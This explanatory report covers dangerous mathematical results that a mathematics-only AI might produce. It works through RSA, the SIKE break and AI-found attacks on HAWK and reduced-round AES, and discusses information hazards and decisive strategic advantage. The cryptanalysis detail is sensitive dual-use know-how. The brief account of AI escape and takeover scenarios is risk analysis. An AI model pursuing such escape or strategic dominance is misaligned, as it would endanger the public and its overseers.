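# Dual-Use Results from Mathematics-Only AI: Codebreaking, Faster Algorithms and Weapons Design

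## Why correct mathematics can be dangerous

In a joint statement on 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI reported that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, but the companies see no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the newer US encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

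Both companies build general-purpose systems, but a much narrower system could in principle make the same kind of discoveries. A mathematics-only AI is a system whose inputs and outputs are all mathematics: statements, proofs, algorithms and computations. A user can enter a conjecture and get back a proof, a counterexample or no answer, or describe a computational problem and get back a procedure for solving it. The results can matter a good deal outside mathematics because encryption, logistics and weapons design all depend on calculation. A dual-use result is a correct result that serves both peaceful and harmful ends. Its holder is the person, company or state that has it and can decide who else learns it.

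Such a machine looks safe, which is why some researchers have proposed theorem provers as a form of safe AI. First, it has no model of people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the design of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to match people across most kinds of thinking), gives reasons for caution about designs that learn human values from behaviour or imitate human thought. A system that works only with groups and graphs contains nothing that would help it flatter or frighten anyone. Second, it has no robot arm, bank account or network connection through which to act. *Provably safe systems* (2023), which argues for building safety into both AI and the infrastructure around it, states the general principle that an AI's computations are "only dangerous for us when they lead to harmful actions". Third, people can check its output, because a formal proof sets out the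 argument in a form that lets a program such as Lean check every step. As long as the statement is the one the user wanted, no mistake or trick in the argument gets through, however clever the machine.

These are good reasons to trust the machine, but not whoever reads its answer. The principle in *Provably safe systems* is true but incomplete, because a person can read a proof and use it to do harm. Checking the proof even helps that person, because it removes doubts that might otherwise stop them from relying on a computer's output in an operation.

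### Two dangers

Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI concerns a system that pursues aims of its own. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, summarises the usual story, in which a research group develops an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. People therefore propose defences such as confining the system, watching it, or trying to give it better aims.

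The other danger is that a harmless system gives its user a true statement that the user finds very useful. This can happen even if the system has no aims and never escapes. Confinement does not prevent it, because the user is allowed to take the answer out.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) drew a similar distinction in *Information Hazards*. In an "information infrastructure misuse hazard", a system works exactly to specification and thereby serves a harmful purpose, as when a worse government inherits its predecessor's database. In an "artificial intelligence hazard", the threat comes from the sophistication of the program itself, as when a superintelligence with only a text window talks its way out of confinement. The mathematical case resembles the database, in that nothing malfunctions. But a theorem stays useful after someone has switched off the machine, while a database has to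 keep running, so the mathematical case is worse in that respect.

Limiting an AI to a narrow field is little reassurance either. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous if it surpassed people only at the abilities a particular harm requires, and names cyberwarfare as one candidate. How much ability is too much depends on the world's defences. Sotala had in mind systems that act on their own, but the argument applies more easily to a tool, because the user already has the other abilities. The remaining question is how much a correct result can help its user, assuming the AI has no goals of its own and all its proofs are right.

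### Hardy's clear conscience

The belief that pure mathematics can do no harm is much older than AI. Its best-known defender was G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge number theorist and pacifist. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940; reissued by Cambridge University Press in 1992), he wrote that "real mathematics has no effects on war" and that nobody had yet found "any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers or relativity".

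Hardy's claim depends on what he means by "real" mathematics. Hardy and Cain's *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (2019), which prints the book with notes by Alan Cain, includes the wartime essay from which the passage grew. In that essay, Hardy counts as real the mathematics that has permanent aesthetic value, that of Fermat, Euler, Gauss and Abel, and he also includes Einstein and Dirac. He knew that gunnery experts and aircraft designers used mathematics, but he excluded ballistics and aerodynamics because he found them "repulsively ugly and intolerably dull". He could therefore conclude that the real mathematician has a clear conscience and a "harmless and innocent" occupation. The mathematics educator Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, calls this the thesis of innocence.

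That stopped being true within five years, when physicists built atomic weapons using the kind of theoretical physics that includes relativity and quantum mechanics. Number theory took longer to be applied. In the 1970s cryptographers began to build schemes whose secrecy depends on problems about whole numbers, such as recovering two large primes from their product. These schemes came to protect bank payments, software updates and government messages. Engineers also use number theory to correct errors in transmitted data. Cain cites a 1970 article in which Norman Levinson pointed out that quadratic reciprocity, a theorem Hardy thought beautiful, is used in the theory of error-correcting codes. Plus, an online mathematics magazine, adds another failed prediction, since satellite navigation uses relativity.

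Cain gives reasons not to judge Hardy too harshly. Hardy argued only that beautiful mathematics happened to be useless, not that it had to be, and he called a military use "very unlikely" for many years rather than impossible. On Cain's reading, Hardy was wrong only about the odds and the time-scale. Even the time-scale was reasonable for number theory, which took three decades to find such a use.

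Mathematicians can't have a clear conscience about a result just because it has no known use, since someone may find one later. Euler proved the theorem behind RSA, the most famous number-theoretic cryptographic scheme, in the eighteenth century. The theorem hurt nobody for about two hundred years, and then people built a cryptosystem on it. The harm an attack can do also depends on what people have built. A fast method for factoring large numbers would have delighted a few dozen specialists in 1940, but today it would let its holder read messages and forge signatures wherever anyone still relies on RSA.

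### True information as a hazard

Bostrom calls the danger from such knowledge an information hazard, which he defines as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and then causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from errors and lies. His paper catalogues information hazards but does not try to settle how common or serious their harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

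Several entries in Bostrom's typology of information hazards apply to mathematics. A data hazard is a specific piece of information, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A complete algorithm for breaking a cipher would also be one. An idea hazard is more general. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and showing that something is possible can prompt others to attempt it. This is probably especially true of mathematics, because anyone who learns that a hard problem has a solution knows where to spend effort and doesn't need scarce materials such as uranium to pursue it. A development hazard arises when progress in a field leads to new capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who the current rivals are. Bostrom's example is physics before 1945. Many physicists had entered the profession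 "for the sheer joy of discovery", in his words, and pure mathematicians such as Hardy had a similar motive.

Bostrom defines information hazards by the spread of information, but a result that only one party has may be more dangerous. His catalogue covers this case from the victim's side as an "enemy hazard", in which an adversary becomes stronger by obtaining information. Publishing a codebreaking method gives it to criminals along with everyone else, while keeping it secret leaves its holder with an advantage that nobody else knows to guard against.

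The most demanding standard for how large the edge could be also comes from Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other things "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more specifically as having effective countermeasures against every move that opponents could make. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now, and that domination may be much harder than destruction because the winner may also have to withstand later attacks.

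Nuclear weapons are currently the main obstacle to a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to build superintelligence, argues that such an advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers an equally demanding standard and suggests new kinds of weapons or much better strategic decision-making as ways to meet it. Most codebreaking would not meet that standard. A state that could read every message its rival sent would still face the rival's missiles, unless the messages revealed where the rival's submarines were or the broken codes let the state tamper with the order to fire.

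An advantage can fall short of that bar and still do a lot of harm. Sotala proposes a second term, "major strategic advantage", for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, and defines a catastrophe as at least ten million deaths. Even smaller advantages are useful. An intelligence service that reads foreign diplomatic cables for a decade does not gain dominance over other countries, but its government enters many negotiations knowing the other side's lowest offer.

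### From theorem to use

Between a proof and any of these advantages lie five links, each with its own question.

| Link | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Is it true? | The proof has a gap, or establishes something other than what the holder needs |
| Algorithm | Does it tell you how? | The proof shows that a method exists without supplying one |
| Cost | Can anyone run it at real sizes? | The method wins only on inputs larger than anyone has |
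| Target | Does anything valuable depend on it? | Nobody has built on the problem, or everyone has moved to something else |
| Use | Can the holder exploit it before others react? | Rivals find the result, steal it or replace what it attacks |

A result is strategically decisive only if all five links hold. Even a result that meets this condition may only help its holder win a trade dispute.

Running time is easy to overlook when judging whether a mathematical result is dangerous, because mathematicians and attackers mean different things by "fast". In theoretical computer science, an algorithm usually counts as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of the input. A common size for RSA keys is 2,048 binary digits. A method that factored a number of that length in *n*³ steps would need 2³³ steps, or about 8.6 billion, which a laptop could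 finish in seconds if the steps were simple. A method that took *n*¹² steps would also count as efficient, but it would need 2¹³² steps, and a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take more than a hundred trillion years. Both methods would be major discoveries, but only the *n*³ method would let an attacker break RSA keys of this size in practice.

A mathematics-only AI could supply the theorem and the algorithm, and could mostly work out the resources needed to run it. Choosing a target and using the result require facts about the world, such as which banks still run the old scheme and how fast a rival ministry can change its keys. The AI has no such information, but its holder already has analysts and agents who can provide it. A system without a model of people or a means of acting is therefore less safe than it appears.

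A developer whose AI finds a dangerous mathematical result may struggle to turn it into a lasting advantage. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a developer is unlikely to build up a huge lead if well-resourced rivals can steal its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a technology which spreads gradually through economies, as those of the Industrial Revolution did, need not give the leader a decisive advantage. Mathematics may be even harder to keep from rivals than weights, because a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while an algorithm may fit on a few sheets of paper.

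Any single theorem is unlikely to get through, because so much can go wrong. If each of the five links holds half the time, given that the earlier ones have held, one result in thirty-two gets through. Those odds are invented, and the true ones must differ widely between fields such as factoring and topology. But a machine can produce many theorems, and at these odds a batch of a hundred independent results would contain at least one success about 96 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because results from the same field tend to fail at the same link and so aren't independent.

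## How a theorem can break public-key cryptography

Mathematical results can be used most directly in codebreaking. In most fields, an engineer has to build something before a theorem can hurt anyone. But an algorithm that recovers secret keys is itself the attack, and the systems that depend on those keys are already in use.

### Public and private keys

For most of history, two people who wanted to write to each other in secret had to agree on a key beforehand, by meeting or by trusting a courier. Public-key cryptography, which Ralph Merkle and, independently, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman invented in the 1970s, removes the need to share a secret key in advance. Each user has two keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it.

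The key pair also works in reverse, as a digital signature. The owner combines a message with the private key to produce a number, and anyone can use the public key to check that the number fits the message. Web browsers check signatures to confirm that they have reached the real site, as Anthropic explains in an account of its codebreaking research. Phones and laptops check them before installing updates. Someone who could forge signatures could send out malicious software under the manufacturer's name, which is arguably worse than reading encrypted messages.

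A public key determines its private key, so an attacker with unlimited time can always work out the private key. Security depends on that calculation taking too long to be practical. Cryptographers assume that it does, and they call this a hardness assumption.

### RSA with small numbers

Diffie and Hellman described public-key encryption and signatures before they could see how to build either, as Rivest (2026), in *On the growth of cryptography*, recalls. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977), in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, supplied a way, which now carries their initials. It needs only whole numbers and remainders, and a toy version fits on a page:

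1. Pick two primes, 61 and 53, and multiply them to get *n* = 3233.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply again: 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. Pick a number that shares no factor with 3120, here *e* = 17.
4. Find the number *d* for which 17 × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3120. It is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.

The owner publishes 3233 and 17 and keeps 2753 and the primes secret. To send the number 65, the sender raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder. This takes only five multiplications, because repeated squaring gives the remainders 992, 1232, 1547 and 789 for the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers, and one more multiplication by 65 gives 2790, which the sender transmits. The owner raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeps the remainder after dividing by 3233, and gets 65 back. Euler's theorem guarantees this, since 17 × 2753 is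 one more than a multiple of 3120.

To sign 65, the owner raises it to the power 2753 instead, which leaves a remainder of 588. Anyone can raise 588 to the 17th power, see that the remainder is 65, and conclude that whoever signed the message knew the private key.

An eavesdropper sees 3233, 17 and 2790. To recover *d*, the eavesdropper needs 3120, and the easy way to get it is to factor 3233. Dividing by each prime in turn succeeds on the sixteenth try, at 53, and the other factor is 61. The eavesdropper can now compute 60 × 52 = 3120 and find *d* with Euclid's algorithm, which is about 2,300 years old and needs three divisions here. The eavesdropper can then read every message and sign anything in the owner's name, without touching the owner's computer.

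Real keys differ mainly in size. A 2,048-bit *n* has about 617 decimal digits, and factoring it by trying primes in turn would take longer than the universe has existed. Real systems also scramble messages before encrypting them, which stops some attacks that work on the toy version. Factoring *n* is enough to break RSA, but nobody knows whether it is necessary. A mathematician might find a way to undo the encryption without factoring *n*.

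### The other assumptions

Other public-key systems rest on different problems from RSA. *The State of the Art in Integer Factoring and Breaking Public-Key Cryptography* traces essentially all public-key cryptography in common use to the first three problems in the table. Systems based on lattice problems are now coming into use as well.

| Problem | Main schemes | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | RSA | Encryption and signatures |
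| Discrete logarithms in finite fields | Diffie–Hellman, DSA | Agreeing on a shared key; signatures |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | Elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, ECDSA, Ed25519 | The same jobs, with shorter keys |
| Lattice problems | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | The same jobs, with intended resistance to quantum computers |

A discrete logarithm is an unknown exponent. For example, 3⁴ = 81 leaves a remainder of 13 on division by 17, so the discrete logarithm of 13 to base 3 is 4. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody has a quick way to find the exponent. Diffie–Hellman key exchange uses this difficulty to let two parties agree on a shared secret. One party keeps the exponent 4 secret and publishes 13, the remainder of 3⁴. The other keeps 6 secret and publishes 15, the remainder of 3⁶. The first raises 15 to the 4th power, the second raises 13 to the 6th, and both get a remainder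 of 16. Elliptic-curve versions replace multiplication with a rule for adding points on a curve. The known attacks on them are much slower, so their keys can be shorter. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes lattice schemes as hiding a secret in a high-dimensional grid that is easy to navigate with the key and very hard to navigate without it.

In a symmetric cipher, by contrast, both parties hold the same key, and the cipher mixes it with the message over many rounds. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used, has ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. AES doesn't require anyone to publish a number that determines the key, so its designers could avoid neat algebraic structure. Its security doesn't depend on a famous problem in number theory, as RSA's depends on factoring, so a single theorem is less likely to break it. But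 the key that AES uses is usually supplied by a public-key scheme. An attacker who breaks that key exchange can get the AES key and read the traffic without finding any flaw in AES.

### Evidence from failure

Claude Shannon proved in 1945 that one cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. It needs a random key as long as the message, shared in advance and never reused, so the parties again need a courier to deliver the key. Nobody has a comparable proof for RSA or AES. In April 2026 Rivest still listed "Is factoring really hard?" among the field's challenges, alongside P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A proof that no fast factoring method exists would also settle P versus NP, because a computer can quickly check a factorisation by multiplying.

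Cryptographers instead have a long record of failed attempts, and such records have misled people before. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons challenged readers to factor 8,616,460,799 and wrote, "I think it unlikely that anyone but myself will ever know". Derrick Lehmer factored it in 1903. In 1977 RSA's inventors published a 129-digit number that they estimated would take 40 quadrillion years to factor. About 600 volunteers finished factoring it seventeen years later, in April 1994, after eight months' work. Faster computers explain part of the difference, and so does the quadratic sieve, an algorithm invented after 1977.

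Failed attempts to solve a problem are evidence about the people who tried as well as about the problem. If a thousand mathematicians with similar training find no attack, another mathematician with that training probably won't either. Their failure is much weaker evidence that a machine would fail if it could draw on every branch of mathematics and follow up ideas too tedious for a person. When such a machine appears, the problem is as hard as before, but cryptographers have less reason to rely on it, even if the machine has found nothing yet. If the machine then worked on factoring for years and got nowhere, they would have better evidence that factoring is hard than any they have now.

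### What factoring costs

The best published method for factoring large RSA keys on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. *CUDA-MPQS* (2026) lists general factoring records up to an 896-bit number in 2026, all set with this method. The number 3233 illustrates the basic idea. The square of 57 is 3249, which is 16, or 4², more than 3233. So 3233 = 57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61. These squares are easy to find because the two primes are so close together. For a real key, the sieve collects an enormous number of partial relations among numbers that have only small prime factors, then uses linear algebra to combine them into two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored.

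If *n* is the number to be factored, the expected number of steps is

exp[(1.923 + o(1)) × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The exponent 1/3 matters most. If it were 1, and the 2/3 were 0, the cost would grow exponentially with the length of the key. If it were 0, and the 2/3 were 1, the cost would grow only as a power of the length, and RSA would be finished. Ignoring the correction, the formula gives about 2⁸⁷ steps for a 1,024-bit key and 2¹¹⁷ for a 2,048-bit key. At a billion billion steps a second, the larger job would take about five billion years.

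These figures look more precise than they are. Le Gluher, Spaenlehauer and Thomé (2020), in *Refined Analysis of the Asymptotic Complexity of the Number Field Sieve*, worked out the terms hidden in the o(1). The first term alone would raise the 2,048-bit estimate to about 2¹⁵⁹, and adding the second would bring it back below 2¹¹⁷. The series starts to converge only for numbers above exp(exp(25)), which are far too large to use as keys. Standards bodies nevertheless choose key sizes by dropping the o(1) and scaling up from a factoring record. This can be inaccurate even when the numbers are close in size. *Computing Power, Key Length and Cryptanalysis. An Unending Battle?* (2020) found that a forecast for the 155-digit challenge, scaled up from the 130-digit one, missed the real effort by a factor of about 34. The formula is also unproved, because it assumes that certain numbers inside the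 algorithm behave like random ones, but it is still the best guide to how much a new theorem might change.

Suppose someone found a factoring method with exponents of 1/4 and 3/4 in place of 1/3 and 2/3, and the same constant. The work needed to factor a 2,048-bit key would drop from about 2¹¹⁷ operations to about 2⁷⁵, and the same machine would finish in about half a day. Keys would need to be roughly 7,300 bits long to bring the work back to 2¹¹⁷. Nobody has published such a method for factoring, but in 2013 mathematicians reached an exponent of 1/4, and then a lower one, for discrete logarithms in certain special fields.

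### Kinds of break

The hypothetical method improves the exponent. The most important real improvement of this kind came in 1988, when John Pollard introduced the idea behind the number field sieve. *Number Field Sieve with Provable Complexity* (2020) describes it as a major improvement on the best methods of the time, which had an exponent of 1/2. If we use the usual constant for the quadratic sieve and again ignore small corrections, that exponent gives a 2,048-bit key a security level of about 146 bits, so Pollard's idea eventually lowered that level by about 29 bits. Defenders can recover from a break like this by lengthening their keys, if they hear about it in time.

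Most advances are smaller. They leave the exponent unchanged and either lower the constant 1.923 or reduce the work in each step, as when AI helped speed up an attack on a weakened version of AES by a factor of a few hundred. Even a thousandfold speedup removes only about ten bits of security, reducing the work from 2¹¹⁷ to 2¹⁰⁷. This matters only for keys already within reach of a rich attacker.

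A structural collapse is much more serious. Someone finds a hidden regularity in the supposedly hard problem, and the computation needed to break the scheme falls to a modest power of the key length. Longer keys then slow down the owner almost as much as the attacker, so users have to abandon the scheme.

Many headlines about "broken encryption" concern coding errors, where the mathematics is sound but a programmer has reused a random number or skipped a check. Anthropic distinguishes the bugs its model found in cryptographic software from the flaws it later found in the algorithms themselves. A patch repairs a coding error, but a mathematical flaw is present in every correct implementation. A formal proof that the program matches its specification would give no protection against such a flaw, because the specification itself is flawed.

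### Shor's algorithm and post-quantum cryptography

One mathematical method for breaking RSA has been public since 1994, when Peter Shor published a fast factoring algorithm for quantum computers, which store information in quantum states. The algorithm finds a period, the number of steps after which a sequence repeats. To factor 3233, for example, it can use the powers of 3, whose remainders after division by 3233 repeat every 260 steps. Halfway through, the 130th power leaves a remainder of 794, and 794² leaves a remainder of 1. Therefore 794² − 1, which equals 793 × 795, is a multiple of 3233. Euclid's algorithm then shows that 793 shares the factor 61 with 3233 and that 795 shares the factor 53. Some starting numbers don't yield factors this way, so the algorithm may have to try more than one.

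An ordinary computer can do all of that except find the period, which for a real key can be far too long to step through. A quantum computer can put a vast range of powers into a single state and make them interfere so that a measurement reveals the period. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the key length. The same idea finds discrete logarithms, both in finite fields and on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer would break the systems in the first three rows of the table. The method doesn't apply to AES, which has no such period.

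Physicists have not built a quantum computer large enough to run Shor's algorithm on the numbers used in public-key cryptography. In 2001, researchers at IBM used the algorithm to factor 15. The algorithm has been complete and proven correct for more than thirty years, so an engineering advance could make it usable without any new mathematics.

Because Shor published his result, defenders have had time to prepare. Post-quantum cryptography consists of schemes that run on ordinary computers but should withstand attack by quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been choosing these schemes through a public contest in which anyone may attack the entries. American and British authorities want the switch to post-quantum cryptography complete by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

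The new schemes also rest on hardness assumptions, most of which have received less scrutiny than factoring. Confidence in lattices has already slipped a little because Anthropic's models found a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the standards (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). An earlier candidate was weakened much more.

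### The fall of SIKE

SIKE was a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a shared key, based on a 2011 method called SIDH. It entered NIST's contest in 2017, and cryptographers liked its short keys. In July 2022, NIST kept it as one of four candidates for a fourth round, according to the agency's *Third Round Status Report*. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium posted a paper showing how to break it.

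The scheme uses maps between elliptic curves, called isogenies, that preserve the rule for adding points. These maps connect the curves into a huge network. Two parties, Alice and Bob, start at the same public curve. Alice takes a secret route made of one type of step, and Bob takes a secret route made of another. Each announces the curve they reached, then repeats their own route from the other's endpoint. Both finish at equivalent curves, which give them their shared key. An eavesdropper knows the start and the two endpoints but not the routes, and in general nobody knows a fast way to find a route between two given curves, even with a quantum computer.

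But Alice needs more information to repeat her route starting from Bob's curve, so Bob also publishes where his secret map sends two agreed points, and Alice does the same for him. Sutherland (2022) notes in the lecture *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that these extra points had always been a concern. For more than a decade, nobody had found a way to use them against the full scheme.

Castryck and Decru found it in a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. The theorem concerns pairs of elliptic curves glued together into a two-dimensional object. From such a pair, one can walk through a network of other two-dimensional objects, almost none of which split back into two curves. The chance of landing on one that does is about 10/*p*, where *p* is the prime number on which the scheme is built. In the smallest version of SIKE submitted to NIST, *p* has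 434 bits. Kani's theorem specifies when the walk must end at a pair of curves.

This lets the attacker test guesses at Bob's key, a string of base-3 digits that describes his route. The attacker guesses the first digit or two, uses Bob's published points to set up the matching walk, and checks where it ends. If the guess is right, Kani's theorem guarantees that the endpoint splits into two curves; if it is wrong, the endpoint almost certainly doesn't split. The attacker keeps the correct digits and moves on to the next ones. In the 434-bit version, Bob's key has 137 digits, which allows more than 10⁶⁵ possible keys. By Sutherland's count of about 9/4 walks per digit, the attacker needs only around 300 walks to find the right one.

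The attack ran on an ordinary computer. According to Sutherland, it solved a small challenge version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in under five minutes on a single processor core. The 434-bit version took about an hour; SoS-VO's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidate Cracked* gives 62 minutes on one core. Longer keys did not prevent the attack, which broke even the largest version, aimed at NIST's highest security level, in about 20 hours.

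*A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* followed soon after with an independently discovered attack. In favourable cases, this attack can recover the whole secret route with a single two-dimensional computation, without guessing digits. One of the paper's authors, Maino, had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas, so the discoveries were not wholly separate.

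The breaking of SIKE shows how a mathematics-only AI could break a cryptographic scheme using only published work. SIKE's specification was public and Kani's theorem had been in print for twenty-five years. The missing step was to see that the theorem applied to the scheme. Castryck and Decru needed no stolen data or special hardware, and they could confirm that their attack worked by running it. They published while SIKE was still a candidate, so NIST could drop it before making it a standard. NIST's *Fourth Round Status Report* (2025), by Alagic, Bros and colleagues, reports that NIST chose a different scheme from that round, HQC, which rests on the difficulty of decoding error-correcting codes. NIST already had a lattice standard for the same purpose and wanted a second one built on different mathematics.

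## What AI systems have found in cryptanalysis

In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, broke HAWK, a candidate post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. It did so by applying published mathematics to a published scheme, much as Castryck and Decru had done to break SIKE. By the end of November, AI systems had also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, helped to set two factoring records, made old RSA keys easier to attack, and found a quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem behind the new US standards. Leaving aside the weaknesses announced on 5 December, whose details are still secret, none of these results breaks the encryption that protects ordinary internet traffic.

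### HAWK and its hidden symmetry

A lattice is an infinite, regular grid of points in some number of dimensions. A basis is a set of steps, called vectors, that can be combined to get from any point of the lattice to any other, and each lattice has many bases. HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. Its secret key is a basis, and its public key gives only the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them.

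Suppose the secret basis in two dimensions is (2, 1) and (5, 3). The public key consists of the vectors' squared lengths, 2² + 1² = 5 and 5² + 3² = 34, and a number that fixes the angle between them, 2×5 + 1×3 = 13. Anyone who finds two whole-number vectors that produce the same three numbers can forge signatures. Cryptographers call this task the lattice isomorphism problem. It takes a few seconds in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

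HAWK keeps its keys short by building them from polynomials instead of unrelated numbers, which gives the lattice extra symmetries. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism, meaning a symmetry beyond the obvious ones, could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size. They did not know how to find such a symmetry, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they saw no effect on HAWK at the time.

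Mythos Preview found one. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out the attack. It starts from a simple operation on polynomials: replace *x* by −*x*, which flips the sign of every odd power, so that 3 + 5*x* − 2*x*² becomes 3 − 5*x* − 2*x*². Applying this to every entry of the secret key *B* gives a flipped key. The attacker wants the matrix *V* that turns *B* into its flipped version, and can find it in three steps:

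1. *V* depends on the secret, but it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The attacker solves them and gets a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original.
2. *V* is one of the shortest vectors in this new lattice. For HAWK-256 there are 258 equally short ones, and an existing algorithm by Léo Ducas finds them all. A parity test rules out every candidate except *V* and −*V*.
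3. *V* supplies the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed. The points that the symmetry leaves in place form another half-size lattice, and its shortest vectors give a working key.

The search for short vectors, known as the shortest vector problem (SVP), takes the most computation. The amount grows exponentially with the dimension, so a smaller dimension reduces it greatly.

| Version | Role | Search dimension, before and after | Estimated cost, before and after |
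|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Challenge for attackers | 211 → 129 | 2⁶⁴ → 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 452 → 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ → 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 940 → 513 | 2²⁸⁸ → 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is roughly true of the search dimension, but the number of bits of security falls by only 28 to 41 per cent. Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server. For HAWK-512 the break is only theoretical. The attack needs fewer operations than the designers said any attack would, but its 2¹⁰⁸ operations would still take about ten million years at a billion billion operations a second.

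HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the key size, but the scheme's main attraction was its efficiency. HAWK left NIST's process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published, according to *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026). The attack does not apply to Falcon, a related signature scheme. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, points out that the attack exploits HAWK's polynomial structure and does not affect the general lattice isomorphism problem.

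The discovery took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. A researcher ran several copies of the model in an isolated environment with published papers, Python and the algebra program Sage. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

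On the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green finds the attack concerning because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of familiar tools. Straznickas and Weis quote NIST's report on the previous round, which had already encouraged more work on this exact problem but said that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system. Those techniques relied on a different symmetry, complex conjugation, and trying the next symmetry is the kind of step a machine can easily take.

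### Seven rounds of AES

AES has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, and the model made much less headway against it. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini) reports that the best attack on the full cipher beats trying every key by only about two bits. The full cipher has at least ten rounds, so cryptanalysts practise on versions with fewer. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks at about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven.

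Mythos Preview improved a seven-round attack from 2013. The attack assumes that the attacker can choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages and see each one encrypted under the same key. Even at a billion billion messages a second, collecting them would take about 1.3 million years.

The attack works inwards from both ends of the cipher. AES treats a message as 16 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Suppose 256 messages enter the middle four rounds, identical except for one byte, which takes every possible value. The byte at a chosen position in each output gives a list of 256 bytes. Four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ conceivable lists, and the attacker stores these in a table in advance. The attacker then guesses the nine bytes of key that govern the outer rounds, uses them to undo those rounds, and looks up the resulting list. If it is in the table, the guess is probably right.

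Each key byte the attacker doesn't have to guess cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256. One way to avoid a guess is to record only features of the list that the unknown byte can't change. For instance, adding an unknown constant to 3, 7 and 12 leaves the differences between successive numbers at 4 and 5, so an attacker can recognise the list without knowing the constant. In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir used a similar trick for a key byte that only shuffles the list, by counting how often each value occurs and ignoring the order.

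The model found a fingerprint of this kind for a byte on the other side of the table. This problem is harder because the byte's effect passes through the S-box, the rule AES uses to replace one byte with another. Many ciphers use an S-box that looks random, but the AES S-box follows a formula that takes a reciprocal in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a linear transformation and adds a constant. The new fingerprint, which the model named the Möbius Bridge, uses ratios in which the unknown byte cancels out.

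Calculating the fingerprint in the obvious way took about 2¹⁹ table lookups per entry, which cancelled the speedup. The model then found shortcuts that reduced this to about 2⁸·⁶. The improved attack takes between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴ operations, depending on how they are counted, instead of 2⁹⁹, so it is 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker still needs all 2¹⁰⁵ messages.

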